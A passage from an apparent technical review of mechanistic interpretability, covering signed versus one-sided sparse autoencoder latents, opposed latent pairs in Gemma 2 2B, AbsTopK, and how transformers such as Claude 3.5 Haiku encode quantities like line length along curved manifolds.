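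### What a successful binary code would show

A convincing binary code would leave the language model unchanged and keep its next-token loss about as low as a continuous code does with the same number of latents, both in total and active at once. It would also have to avoid latents that are on for half of all tokens and separate latents for different strengths of one feature. Such a code would be strong evidence that two values per feature are enough for what the model does on the tested text, but, as with binarised circuit nodes, it wouldn't prove that the model's own values fall into two groups. None of the experiments above meets all these conditions. Some features should fail them, such as the latents discussed later that encode order by magnitude. Quirke and colleagues themselves suggest a mixture of binary and continuous latents.

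Reconstruction loss cannot show whether a binary code discards information the network uses, because it measures the size of an error and not its effect on later layers. Suppose a latent has the values 4 and 9 equally often, and a binary code replaces both with 6.5. The squared error is always 6.25. This does no harm if the next layer treats all values above 1 alike, but if the layer's output depends on whether the value exceeds 6, it will now be wrong half the time. Replacing 0.9 and 1.1 with 1 gives a squared error of only 0.01, but it removes the difference that a layer with a threshold of 1 depends on.

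A few very large values can also hide most of the error. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found models in which up to 99.9 per cent of the variance in activation vectors lies along a single direction. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction perfectly but misses a third of the other variance still explains about 99.97 per cent of the total. Delisle and Tan report a real case in which an autoencoder explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction.

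Next-token loss is a better measure because it depends on what the model uses. But it can also rise for reasons other than the lost strengths, such as binary training finding worse directions. To isolate the effect of the strengths, one could take a trained continuous autoencoder and swap each latent's values only among the tokens where that latent is active, as in causal scrubbing. The latents would keep the same directions, "on" tokens and range of values, so any rise in next-token loss beyond what the autoencoder itself causes would come from giving tokens the wrong strengths.

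## Signed features and opposed pairs

An ordinary autoencoder keeps a feature's strength, unlike a binary one, but it tends to split a signed feature into two latents with opposite directions. Wieciech and colleagues measured the effect of this on artificial data with 128 signed features in vectors of 512 entries. With 128 one-sided latents, the autoencoder recovered the positive values only moderately well and lost the negative ones, and its mean squared error was 0.0130. The error fell to 0.00996 with either 256 one-sided latents or 128 signed ones.

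If a language model has many such axes, one-sided autoencoders trained on it should contain many opposed pairs.

### Opposed pairs in Gemma 2 2B

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* searched for such pairs in autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. It gives each latent $i$ a score based on its encoder vector $e_i$ and its decoder direction $d_i$:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

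If another latent has a cosine of −0.95 with latent $i$ in both the encoder and the decoder, the score is about 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, but the study found no such pairs.

Latents that were active more often had higher scores. Most dense latents, especially those active on more than 30 per cent of tokens, scored above 0.9. The trend also appeared in a different type of autoencoder and in GPT-2. We would expect this trend if the model stores a value along some direction at nearly every token, because the autoencoder would then need one frequently active latent for each side of that direction.

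An experiment at layer 25 tested whether the dense latents come from Gemma or from the autoencoder's training. The researchers removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from Gemma's activation vectors and trained a new autoencoder on the remainder. The new autoencoder learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of rarer latents had no comparable effect. The dense activity therefore comes from Gemma's activation vectors. Individual pairs may still mix several features, because latents that are often active together can divide a subspace in many ways.

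Some pairs have no fixed meaning. In one text, one latent of a pair in layer 12 seemed to follow facts about a casino, and the other the search for a buyer. In another text, they seemed to follow healthcare and a press conference. To test such pairs, the researchers had Gemma continue a text with and without steering. To steer it, they removed both latents' directions, then added one back at twice its original strength in that text. Another language model judged which latent's earlier passages the continuation resembled. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5 per cent of the verdicts that changed moved in the intended direction.

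The judge could rarely do this with passages from other texts. For the 11 pairs reported in detail, it called 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when the example passages came from the same text, but 53 to 80 per cent when they came from others. These pairs may switch between two current topics. Their two sides have different effects, but what each side stands for depends on the text.

Another pair, in layer 25, tracks how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Its direction barely favours any particular token. Removing the direction changed the spread much less when the researchers held the final normalisation factor fixed, so it seems to work by changing the length of the vector being normalised. A longer vector is scaled down more, which makes the probabilities more even.

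A signed value can only work this way if the vector already has a constant component along the direction. Without one, +3 and −3 would change the vector's length by the same amount. If the constant component is 10 and the rest of the vector has length 10, a value of +3 gives a total length of 16.4 and −3 gives 12.2.

### Keeping the largest values of either sign

An autoencoder can avoid opposed pairs if its latents may be negative. Zhu and colleagues derive their version, AbsTopK, from the problem of approximating a list $u$ of encoder outputs by a list $z$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries:

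$$\min_z \; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (z_i - u_i)^2$$

Setting an entry to zero adds $\tfrac{1}{2}u_i^2$ to the objective, and keeping it adds nothing. The solution therefore keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If $z$ may not be negative, the best $z_i$ for a negative $u_i$ is zero, so keeping that entry does not reduce the objective. The solution is then ordinary TopK.

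For $u = (3, -5, 1, -2)$ and $k = 2$, AbsTopK gives $(3, -5, 0, 0)$, with a squared error of 5. TopK gives $(3, 0, 1, 0)$, with a squared error of 29. These errors are in the encoder's outputs, though, and a TopK autoencoder can learn a separate latent that has the value +5 in place of the −5.

Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK reconstructed activations better at most of the sparsity levels they tried, and it also preserved more of the models' next-token performance. In one example, a latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

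They also ran six tests of how well latents isolate concepts. The table averages the scores over eight layers, two from each model. Higher scores are better.

| Test | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU | Layers where AbsTopK led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising concepts from a few latents | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |
| Separating facts about an entity (RAVEL) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |
| Removing dangerous biology knowledge | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 6 of 8 |
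| Avoiding latents that absorb other features | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |
| Removing a misleading cue (SCR) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 8 of 8 |
| Disturbing one concept alone (TPP) | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 8 of 8 |

AbsTopK's advantage is clearest on the last two tests, which Wieciech and colleagues left out of their own evaluation because of doubts raised in a 2026 audit about the tests' reliability. On the other four tests, its average gain over the better of the two other methods is only 0.01 to 0.02.

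For steering, Zhu and colleagues added a supervised baseline, difference in means. It takes the average activation vector of texts that have a property and subtracts the average of texts that lack it. The table gives each model's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, followed by its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model and layer | Unsteered | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference in means |
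|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 79.1 / 75.0 | 78.2 / 75.2 | 81.3 / 75.9 | 80.6 / 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 78.5 / 75.7 | 77.0 / 75.0 | 79.0 / 76.4 | 80.0 / 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 69.5 / 48.8 | 69.8 / 49.1 | 70.2 / 51.3 | 70.8 / 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 69.8 / 48.2 | 70.2 / 48.5 | 71.7 / 51.0 | 72.0 / 50.8 |

AbsTopK beat both one-sided autoencoders on both scores in every row, by 0.4 to 3.1 points on HarmBench. It roughly matched difference in means without needing labelled texts. But the goal in this experiment is only to move the model towards safer answers, so the scores are weak evidence of whether reversing the sign would make the same latents produce the opposite behaviour.

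### A signed latent with a dead zone

AbsTopK always selects the same number of latents. Wieciech and colleagues' design lets each latent decide for itself by giving it a dead zone, a range around zero in which it stays off. The latent first computes $t = d \cdot (x - b)$, the position of the activation vector along its direction. In the simplest version, and without one learned offset, its value is

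$$a = \begin{cases} \gamma\, t & \text{if } |\alpha t + \beta| > \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are learned numbers. With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\delta = 2$, inputs of 3 and −3 keep their values and an input of 1 becomes 0. An older method, soft thresholding, subtracts the threshold from every active value. It would turn 3 into 1 and so understate the feature's strength.

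The researchers compared 16,384 signed latents with 32,768 one-sided ones, with about 64 active per token, at each of the three places studied in Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The share of variance explained differed by −0.8 to +2.2 percentage points. The share of dead latents, which are never active, was 35 to 82 points lower with signed latents.

The gain from signs alone is smaller and depends on the location in the network. With equal numbers of latents, the signed version explained 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points more variance at the MLP outputs, 0.6 to 0.8 points less at the attention outputs, and about the same in the residual stream.

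Wieciech and colleagues then varied the design at Pythia-1B's MLP output, with 32,768 latents in every version.

| Version | Variance explained | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| Full signed design | 74.1% | 0.8% |
| Same scale for both signs | 74.2% | 0.9% |
| Dead zone very narrow at the start | 71.5% | 26.9% |
| AbsTopK selection with the new magnitudes | 72.4% | 41.4% |
| One-sided gated autoencoder | 71.1% | 73.7% |
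| AbsTopK | 66.6% | 0.0% |

AbsTopK allows both signs but explained less variance than the one-sided gated autoencoder, so allowing negative values does not guarantee better reconstruction. The two also have different encoders, so the gap may not be due to sign alone. The gated autoencoder failed without an extra training term that rebuilds the activation vector from the gate's own values, with only about two latents active per token and 98 per cent dead.

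The design can also be unstable. In SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, the full-width version's reconstruction collapsed soon after the thresholds began to train. None of the runs that reset the thresholds of dead latents collapsed.

### When one latent joins two unrelated features

A signed latent may combine two features merely because they never occur together. Suppose a feature for French text has direction $u = (1, 0)$ and a feature for tokens inside Python brackets has direction $v = (0, 1)$. A single latent along $(0.71, -0.71)$ can represent French as a positive value and brackets as a negative one. For a French token, the latent's value is 0.71 and the reconstruction is $(0.5, -0.5)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, which loses half of the squared length.

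More generally, let $c$ be the cosine between the directions of two equally common features that never occur together. Wieciech and colleagues show that, when $c$ is zero or negative, the best single direction loses a share

$$\frac{1 + c}{2}$$

of the squared length. The loss is zero for exactly opposite directions, a quarter for $c = -0.5$ and a half for perpendicular ones. An autoencoder with too few latents may accept such a loss because it frees a latent for something else.

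The blinded audit mentioned earlier covered 150 latents that used both signs. Two language models independently described the texts on each side, then judged how the sides were related. They reached a consensus on 135 latents and judged the sides to be coherent opposites for only 2 of them. One of these 2 contrasted concrete, countable nouns with abstract plural ones.

The judges said that 64 per cent of the latents paired unrelated features. The figure was 65 per cent for random pairings of sides from different latents, 59 per cent for AbsTopK latents and 63 per cent for nearly opposite pairs of one-sided latents. A pair of opposed latents in an ordinary autoencoder is therefore no better evidence of a meaningful axis than a single signed latent.

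The judges were imperfect. They found both sides at least partly interpretable for only 36 per cent of the latents. When the texts from a single side were split in half and presented as two sides, the judges recognised a relation in 75 per cent of cases. However, they correctly identified all four clear opposites included as a check.

The same latents did much better in a causal test. Wieciech and colleagues set each latent to a strongly negative value and to a strongly positive one, and recorded how the log-probability of every next token changed in each case. The score is the negative of the correlation between the two sets of changes, so it is 1 when the changes are exactly opposite.

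| What the researchers changed | Score |
|---|---|
| Signed latents with a dead zone, average by place | 0.52 to 0.97 |
| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Random directions, changes of equal size | −0.49 to −0.35 |
| Nearly opposite pairs of one-sided latents | −0.71 to −0.38 |

The negative scores mean that both changes affected the predictions in a similar way. With random directions, both simply made the predictions worse.

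The result for one-sided pairs seems to conflict with the successful steering in Gemma. But the Gemma experiment used frequent pairs from the middle layers and evaluated the topic of whole continuations, whereas Wieciech and colleagues matched pairs by geometry and compared next-token probabilities.

### Tests for a true signed axis

The causal scores do not distinguish opposed properties from unrelated ones. In the example with French and brackets, a positive value adds $u$ and removes $v$, and a negative value does the reverse, so the effects are opposite even though the properties are unrelated. Three further checks can help to tell the two cases apart.

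Mutual exclusion is one piece of evidence that two properties form an opposed pair, but a latent's own values can't establish it, because no latent can be positive and negative at once. Likewise, two latents with exactly opposite encoder vectors and thresholds of at least zero can never be active together, whatever they represent. The researcher therefore has to label the two properties in the text independently, for example with separate probes.

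Testing whether two properties exclude each other also requires enough labelled tokens. If two unrelated properties each occur on 1 per cent of tokens, about ten in 100,000 tokens should have both, so finding none would be evidence that they exclude each other. If each occurs on 0.1 per cent, the expected number is 0.1, so finding none is likely even if the properties are unrelated. Properties can also exclude each other without being opposites. For example, no token is both an Arabic word and a Python keyword, but neither property is the opposite of the other.

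A sharper causal test estimates a separate direction for each property by comparing texts that have the property with neutral texts. The researcher then subtracts a multiple of the first direction alone from the activations. If the two properties are opposite ends of one axis, this should make outputs associated with the second property more likely. In the French example, subtracting $u$ leaves the bracket feature unchanged. The change has to be of a realistic size, because the model responds almost linearly to very small changes, and adding and subtracting any direction would then seem to have opposite effects.

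Another test is to check the midpoint of the axis. A review that is half praise and half complaint should fall near zero on a sentiment axis, and setting the value to zero should lead the model to predict balanced text. Some axes have no halfway point. On the axis for quote type, for example, zero means there is no quote.

The joined latent is also zero when neither feature is present, so the researcher has to create the combination that normally never occurs. A French comment inside Python brackets might give the activation vector $u + v = (1, 1)$. The latent is then $0.71 - 0.71 = 0$, even though the vector contains both features.

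This test should use the position $t$ along the direction rather than the latent's value, because a dead zone turns all small values into exactly zero. In Wieciech and colleagues' trained autoencoders, the value also jumped, typically by 19 to 66 per cent of its usual size, as a latent left its dead zone. The Gemma study used positions along the direction to search for latents that track a token's place in a sentence or paragraph, which avoided a similar problem.

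### One-sided and two-sided neurons

Neurons in a language model can have the same restriction as SAE latents. The table shows the outputs of four kinds of neuron for the same weighted sum. Tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1. For the gated neuron, the sum in the table is $h$, and the other sum, $g$, is fixed at 3.

| Weighted sum | ReLU | GELU | tanh | SwiGLU, $g = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
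| −2 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.96 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.76 | −2.86 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.95 | 0.96 | 5.72 |

GELU is nearly one-sided, because its negative outputs never go below about −0.17 and return toward zero as the sum becomes more negative. Tanh treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, and its output barely changes once the input is large in either direction, so it suits values near −1 and +1. A gated neuron can use $g$ to represent whether a feature is present and $h$ to represent its sign and size.

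One-sided neurons don't prevent the residual stream from holding signed features. Two of them can pass on a signed value exactly, because

$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = x$$

and the same holds for GELU. Each neuron handles one side, and their output weights have opposite signs. This is the same arrangement as a pair of opposed latents.

The choice of activation function can also affect which representations a network learns. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024), Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi reported that tanh networks with one hidden layer tended to reflect the structure of the target outputs, while ReLU networks kept more of the structure of the inputs. They attributed the difference to ReLU being flat on only one side, which leads its neurons to specialise in different regions of the input. Transformers have many layers and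 a residual stream, so the result may not apply to them.

Whittington and colleagues argued in 2022, in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, that neurons whose outputs can't be negative tend to represent one independent factor each if activity and large weights are costly. A small calculation illustrates the part about activity. Let $x$ and $y$ be independent factors, each equally often +1 or −1, and measure a neuron's cost by its average squared output. Two neurons can store the factors separately as $x + 1$ and $y + 1$, where the added 1 keeps the outputs from going negative. Each neuron then outputs 0 or 2, so the total cost is 4. They can also store the mixtures

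$$\frac{x + y}{\sqrt{2}} + \sqrt{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{x - y}{\sqrt{2}} + \sqrt{2}$$

which need larger constants because $x$ and $y$ sometimes reach their extremes together. The total cost is then 6. If outputs could be negative, neither arrangement would need a constant and both would cost 2.

The advantage of separate neurons depends on the factors being independent. Suppose instead that exactly one factor is nonzero at a time, with all four possibilities equally common. Separate neurons then have a total mean squared activity of 3. The mixtures need constants of only $1/\sqrt{2}$ and have a total of 2, so non-negative neurons now need less activity if they mix the two factors.

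## How transformers represent quantities

Many properties a model needs to represent are quantities, such as the depth of a bracket or the length of a line. The bracket circuit stores list depth as the size of a single value. A model can also spread a quantity over many features, each of which responds to a narrow range of values. Each feature looks like an on-off detector on its own, but together the features encode a graded variable.

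### One magnitude or many range detectors

Suppose a model has to store a count between 20 and 60. A magnitude code uses one feature, whose value is the count divided by 60. A range-detector code might use three features with peaks at 20, 40 and 60, each falling linearly to zero at a distance of 20 from its peak.

| Count | Magnitude | Detector 20 | Detector 40 | Detector 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
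| 20 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle detector's strength shows how far the count is from 40, and its neighbours show in which direction. Someone who studied only the middle detector might ignore its strength and conclude that it means "about 40". Setting every positive value to 1 would give all counts from 41 to 59 the same code. A binary autoencoder would need more detectors, each narrower, to tell these counts apart, much as Cho and colleagues' binary code seemed to split continuous attributes across several latents.

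As the count rises, the activation vector moves from the first detector's direction to the second's and then to the third's. The path has a corner at 40, but smoother detectors would make it a curve. Researchers call such a curve a one-dimensional manifold because one number gives the position along it, although it may bend through several dimensions.

A linear probe's success doesn't show whether a model represents a count as a single magnitude or across several detectors, because a probe can recover the count from either. For example, if a count of 45 activates three detectors at 0, 0.75 and 0.25, a probe with weights of 20, 40 and 60 on them outputs $0.75 \times 40 + 0.25 \times 60 = 45$.

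### Counting characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned documents often have a fixed line width, so a model trained on them has to predict where lines end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one of the paper's texts, lines have at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add nine, including the space before it, so the model should start a new line. A shorter word, such as "tin", would fit. The model isn't given the lengths of its tokens, so it has to work out the current line's length, the maximum width and the next word's length.

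A linear probe after the model's second layer explained 98.5 per cent of the variance in the character count, which is consistent with a single magnitude. However, the average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of the variance among them. Using a sparse dictionary similar to an autoencoder's, Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features whose activation rises to a peak and then falls as the count increases. For example, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Two features are active at most counts, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. The ten features alone reconstruct nearly the whole curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

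Removing the dimensions that contain the curve raised the model's loss substantially only where the next token was a newline. In the "aluminum" text, the researchers also replaced the average vector for the true count with the average vector for a different count. Making this replacement in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

Several attention heads build the curve together. Each of the important heads in the first layer attends to the last newline for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over more recent tokens. Its output is roughly the number of tokens in the line times four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. A single head's outputs lie almost on a straight line, but the heads shift their attention at different distances from the newline and write in different directions, so the sum of their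 outputs forms a curve.

This mechanism should cause an error when `@@` appears in ordinary text, because some of the heads also attend to that marker. It is used in files that list changes to code, where a line count may have to restart. Inserting `@@` into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length disrupted the prediction of a new line. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had only a moderate effect.

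### How an attention head compares two counts

To detect the end of a line, the model has to compare the character count with the permitted width. At each newline token, it represents the width of the line that token ends, also along a curve. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads use the current count as the query and the width as the key.

A circle is enough to show how this works. Let the query for count $i$ and the key for width $k$ be

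$$q_i = \big(\cos\theta(i+\epsilon),\ \sin\theta(i+\epsilon)\big), \qquad k_k = (\cos\theta k,\ \sin\theta k)$$

where $\theta$ is a small angle and $\epsilon$ is a fixed offset, which the head can add by rotating the circle. Their inner product is

$$q_i \cdot k_k = \cos\theta(i + \epsilon - k)$$

The score depends only on the difference between the count $i$ and the width $k$, and it peaks at $i = k - \epsilon$. With an offset $\epsilon$ of 5, the head attends most strongly to the newline when the count is 45 characters if the width is 50, and 95 if the width is 100.

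A head can't do this if its query and key each consist of one magnitude, because the score is then the product of the two. A count of 45 scores 2,250 with a width of 50 and 4,500 with a width of 100, even though the first line has 5 characters left and the second has 55. Adding constants doesn't help, because for any given width the score still either only rises or only falls as the count increases.

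In Haiku's residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head applies its query and key weights, the similarity reaches nearly 1 for counts slightly below the width. Another randomly chosen head in the same layer produces almost no such alignment.

The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous, because a hill-shaped response reaches the same height on both sides of its peak. For example, one of Haiku's heads produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model therefore uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs separates all the distances in this range.

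The last step uses something closer to magnitudes. Late in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next token lie along only moderately curved paths in nearly perpendicular directions. A single weighted sum can then subtract the token's length from the number of characters left, and a negative result means that the token doesn't fit. A dividing plane based on average vectors ranked a random case with a newline above a random case without one about 91 per cent of the time. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that less curvature is enough here because the range is small, about 15 characters instead of 150.

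### Why a curve gives finer resolution

By the earlier estimate, a single feature with 150 levels tolerates interference of only 1/300 of its largest value. Increasing that value would make the feature interfere more with everything else in the vector.

Placing counts along a curve can move neighbouring counts farther apart without making any vector longer. The table compares ways to place 150 counts using vectors no longer than 1.

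| Arrangement | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Two circles at different speeds | 4 | 0.21 |
| A perpendicular direction for each count | 150 | 1.41 |

The third row places count $n$ at

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(\cos\phi,\ \sin\phi,\ \cos 7\phi,\ \sin 7\phi), \qquad \phi = \frac{2\pi n}{150}$$

The second circle turns seven times while the first turns once, which makes the path much longer. A straight line with the same distance between neighbours would run from about −16 to 16.

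Normalisation also makes straight lines a worse way to represent quantities, because it largely removes a vector's length. If nothing else were in the vector, all points on a ray from zero would become identical. Adding a constant component keeps them distinct, but the whole line then covers an angle of less than 180 degrees, however long it is.

The winding path also brings some distant counts closer together. In the four-dimensional example, the cosine similarity of two counts drops to about −0.05 when they are 11 apart, then rises to 0.81 at 21 apart. Haiku's count vectors have a similar pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They show that ringing appears when vectors that each resemble only their neighbours are fitted into a few dimensions as accurately as possible. Softmax reduces the harm from this similarity between distant counts by giving most of the attention to the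 highest score.

Even Haiku's early character count is approximate. A set of 150 probes, one for each count, had a typical error of five characters after the second layer.

### Counting curves in open models

Several open models have similar curves. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and examined models from five families. In Llama 3.1-8B, three dimensions captured 97 per cent of the variance among the average vectors. Many sparse-autoencoder latents had hill-shaped responses, and the peaks of the top 20 were spread across almost the whole line. Automatically generated descriptions of the latents often missed their role in counting, perhaps because each description comes from a latent's strongest examples.

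Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent of the newlines correctly, compared with 19.7 per cent for the larger GPT-2 XL, so size alone did not determine whether a model could count. T-Tech suspects that a difference in training data explains the gap. The evidence from the latents is correlational.

A curved representation can also encode magnitude. According to *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), two of the three main components in Llama 3.1-8B rotate as the count grows, while the third rises almost steadily. A later layer could get a rough size from the third component and use the other two to make it more precise.

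*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned to break text into lines of a fixed width. The curve formed at about the time the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the dimensions that would later hold the curve had no effect early in training, but did more damage as the curve formed.

### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

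In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined whether other quantities form curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activation vectors for each value of a quantity and counted how many dimensions captured 90 per cent of the variance among the averages. They also trained linear probes. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

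| Quantity | Values | Dimensions | Best probe score on new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 1 | 53–57% |
| Table column | 0–8 | 1 | 98–99.6% |
| Indentation level | 0–5 | 2–3 | 94–95% |
| Table row | 0–14 | 1–4 | 75–82% |
| Size of a number (power of ten) | 0–8 | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

Bassi and Tomar interpret the single dimension for brackets and columns as a replication of the counting curve. But if one dimension captures nearly all the variance, the averages lie close to a straight line, unlike the helix in Haiku. For table columns, a magnitude code seems to fit the result at least as well as a counting curve.

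It is doubtful that the models represent bracket depth even as an ordered line. In the smaller Gemma model, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 stood clearly apart. If ten of eleven points coincide, one dimension captures all the variance even if the ten are in no particular order. Such a representation mainly separates "outside all brackets" from "inside", which is a binary feature. The probe also scored at least 99 per cent on its training tokens but little more than half that on new ones. Bassi and Tomar suspect that it relied on which bracket character a token contained.

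The clearest failure was for the size of a number, where the averages formed no ordered curve in any model. In the Gemma autoencoders, 10 to 12 of the top 20 latents at the best layer were selective for certain sizes, but their responses were erratic and none rose or fell steadily with size. Some heads in Qwen3 strongly rearranged the averages but did not keep them in order. Qwen3's heads did keep the order for indentation, and in some middle layers the averages lay close to a single line.

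Transformers may represent numbers differently. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues report in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* that different families of language models develop equivalent input vectors for numbers, built from sine waves. Averaging these vectors over all numbers with the same power of ten would cancel much of the sine-wave pattern.

In a final experiment, Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's position along the three main directions with that of a token that had a different value. For indentation in the smaller Gemma model, this lowered the probe's accuracy from 93 to 43 per cent, while doing the same along three random directions had almost no effect. The probe therefore read the quantity mainly from these three main directions, but the experiment didn't measure whether the model's own predictions depend on them.

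### A number line from neighbouring comparisons

A straight line suits tasks that only require finding which of two items is larger, because the sign of the difference between their positions gives the answer. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer transformers to compare items in a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20. The training data contained only pairs of neighbours, such as A before B and B before C, and the models were then tested on items further apart. With 15 items, the model trained on 28 ordered pairs and was tested on 182 new ones.

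Singh describes accuracy on these unseen pairs as at ceiling but gives no percentage in the text. The items' vectors lined up in the hidden order. For 15 items, the correlation between rank and position along the main direction was 0.96. The models were also more confident when two items were farther apart, as people and animals are in similar experiments.

A short calculation explains the line. Suppose the model gives item $i$ a score $s_i$ and decides by comparing scores. Training demands a margin of at least $\gamma$ between neighbours, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours small scores. The model then has to solve

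$$\min \sum_i s_i^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad s_{i+1} - s_i \ge \gamma$$

For four items, the solution is $-1.5\gamma$, $-0.5\gamma$, $0.5\gamma$ and $1.5\gamma$. The margins between adjacent items add up, so the answers for distant pairs are also correct. Without weight decay, the order did not form in Singh's models.

The trained models placed the first and last items further out than this solution does. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour each, but the calculation already accounts for that and still gives equal spacing. The number line was also temporary, since both the order and the accuracy on unseen pairs got worse with further training. Singh took all measurements when accuracy on those pairs was highest, so they describe each run at its best.

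In the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Singh found a partial order for digits and for words such as "tiny" and "enormous". Months fitted a line poorly, with a correlation of 0.41, presumably because December is next to January. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) attribute such shapes to the statistics of text. How often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. They prove that in word vectors learned from such statistics, months lie on a circle and years lie along a smooth curve. In moderately large vectors, the shape remains even if one removes every sentence that mentions two months together.

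### Sequence position as scale in recurrent networks

Magnitude can also serve as an address. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single state vector. The task was to repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks stored a token along the same direction whatever its position and used the scale to mark the position. A simplified state for the sequence $a, b, c$ is

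$$h = a + 0.1\,b + 0.01\,c$$

The output layer first detects $a$, the largest term. The network then receives $a$ as its next input and subtracts it from the state, which leaves $b$ as the largest term, and so on. A linear probe failed to read all the tokens at once, because every direction contains a mixture of positions.

To test this account, the researchers changed one stored token and checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence. They compared changes at a learned scale for each position with changes to a separate set of dimensions for each position.

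| Entries in the state | Separate dimensions | Learned scales |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

The larger networks had enough dimensions to use separate ones, and they did. Changing the scale also worked in these networks, probably because it could have a similar effect to the way they gradually stop writing to different dimensions. The success of one kind of change therefore doesn't rule out another encoding.

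Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, which keep a vector for every token and have less need to pack a whole sequence into a single vector. But small transformers can encode the order of two tokens by relative magnitude, as discussed later.

### Scaling along a direction or moving along the curve

An intervention can distinguish a magnitude code from range detectors if its expected result differs between the two. The table shows three changes to the code with peaks at 20, 40 and 60.

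| Change | Magnitude code | Range detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Double the stored vector for 40 | 80 | Still 40, but stronger |
| Go halfway from 20 to 60 in a straight line | 40 | Half 20 and half 60 |
| Replace the vector for 40 with the one for 60 | 60 | 60 |

The third change is the one Gurnee and colleagues made in the "aluminum" text. That change showed that the model uses the count, but it would have worked with either code.

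The second change resembles an experiment in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which used a language model whose predictions followed a bell curve with a given mean. Moving the activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for 700 made the predictions far too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Moving the activations along a curve through the average vectors for intermediate means shifted the centre of the predictions without changing their bell shape.

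A fair comparison between moving activations along a curve and moving them in a straight line has to change the same part of the activation vector in both cases. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) changed only 64 dimensions when moving along the curve and kept the rest of each vector, but replaced the entire vector when moving in a straight line. If the straight line gives a worse result, the cause could be the lost information rather than the path.

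The outcome also depends on how later layers read the detectors. A neuron that sums them with weights of 20, 40 and 60 gets 40 at the halfway point and 80 after doubling, as if the model had stored one magnitude. A boundary head that matches positions on two curves would respond differently. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect on the model's behaviour, such as the probability of a newline, and test several widths, because a magnitude and a curve can produce the same result at a single width.

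## Boolean combinations of features in trained transformers

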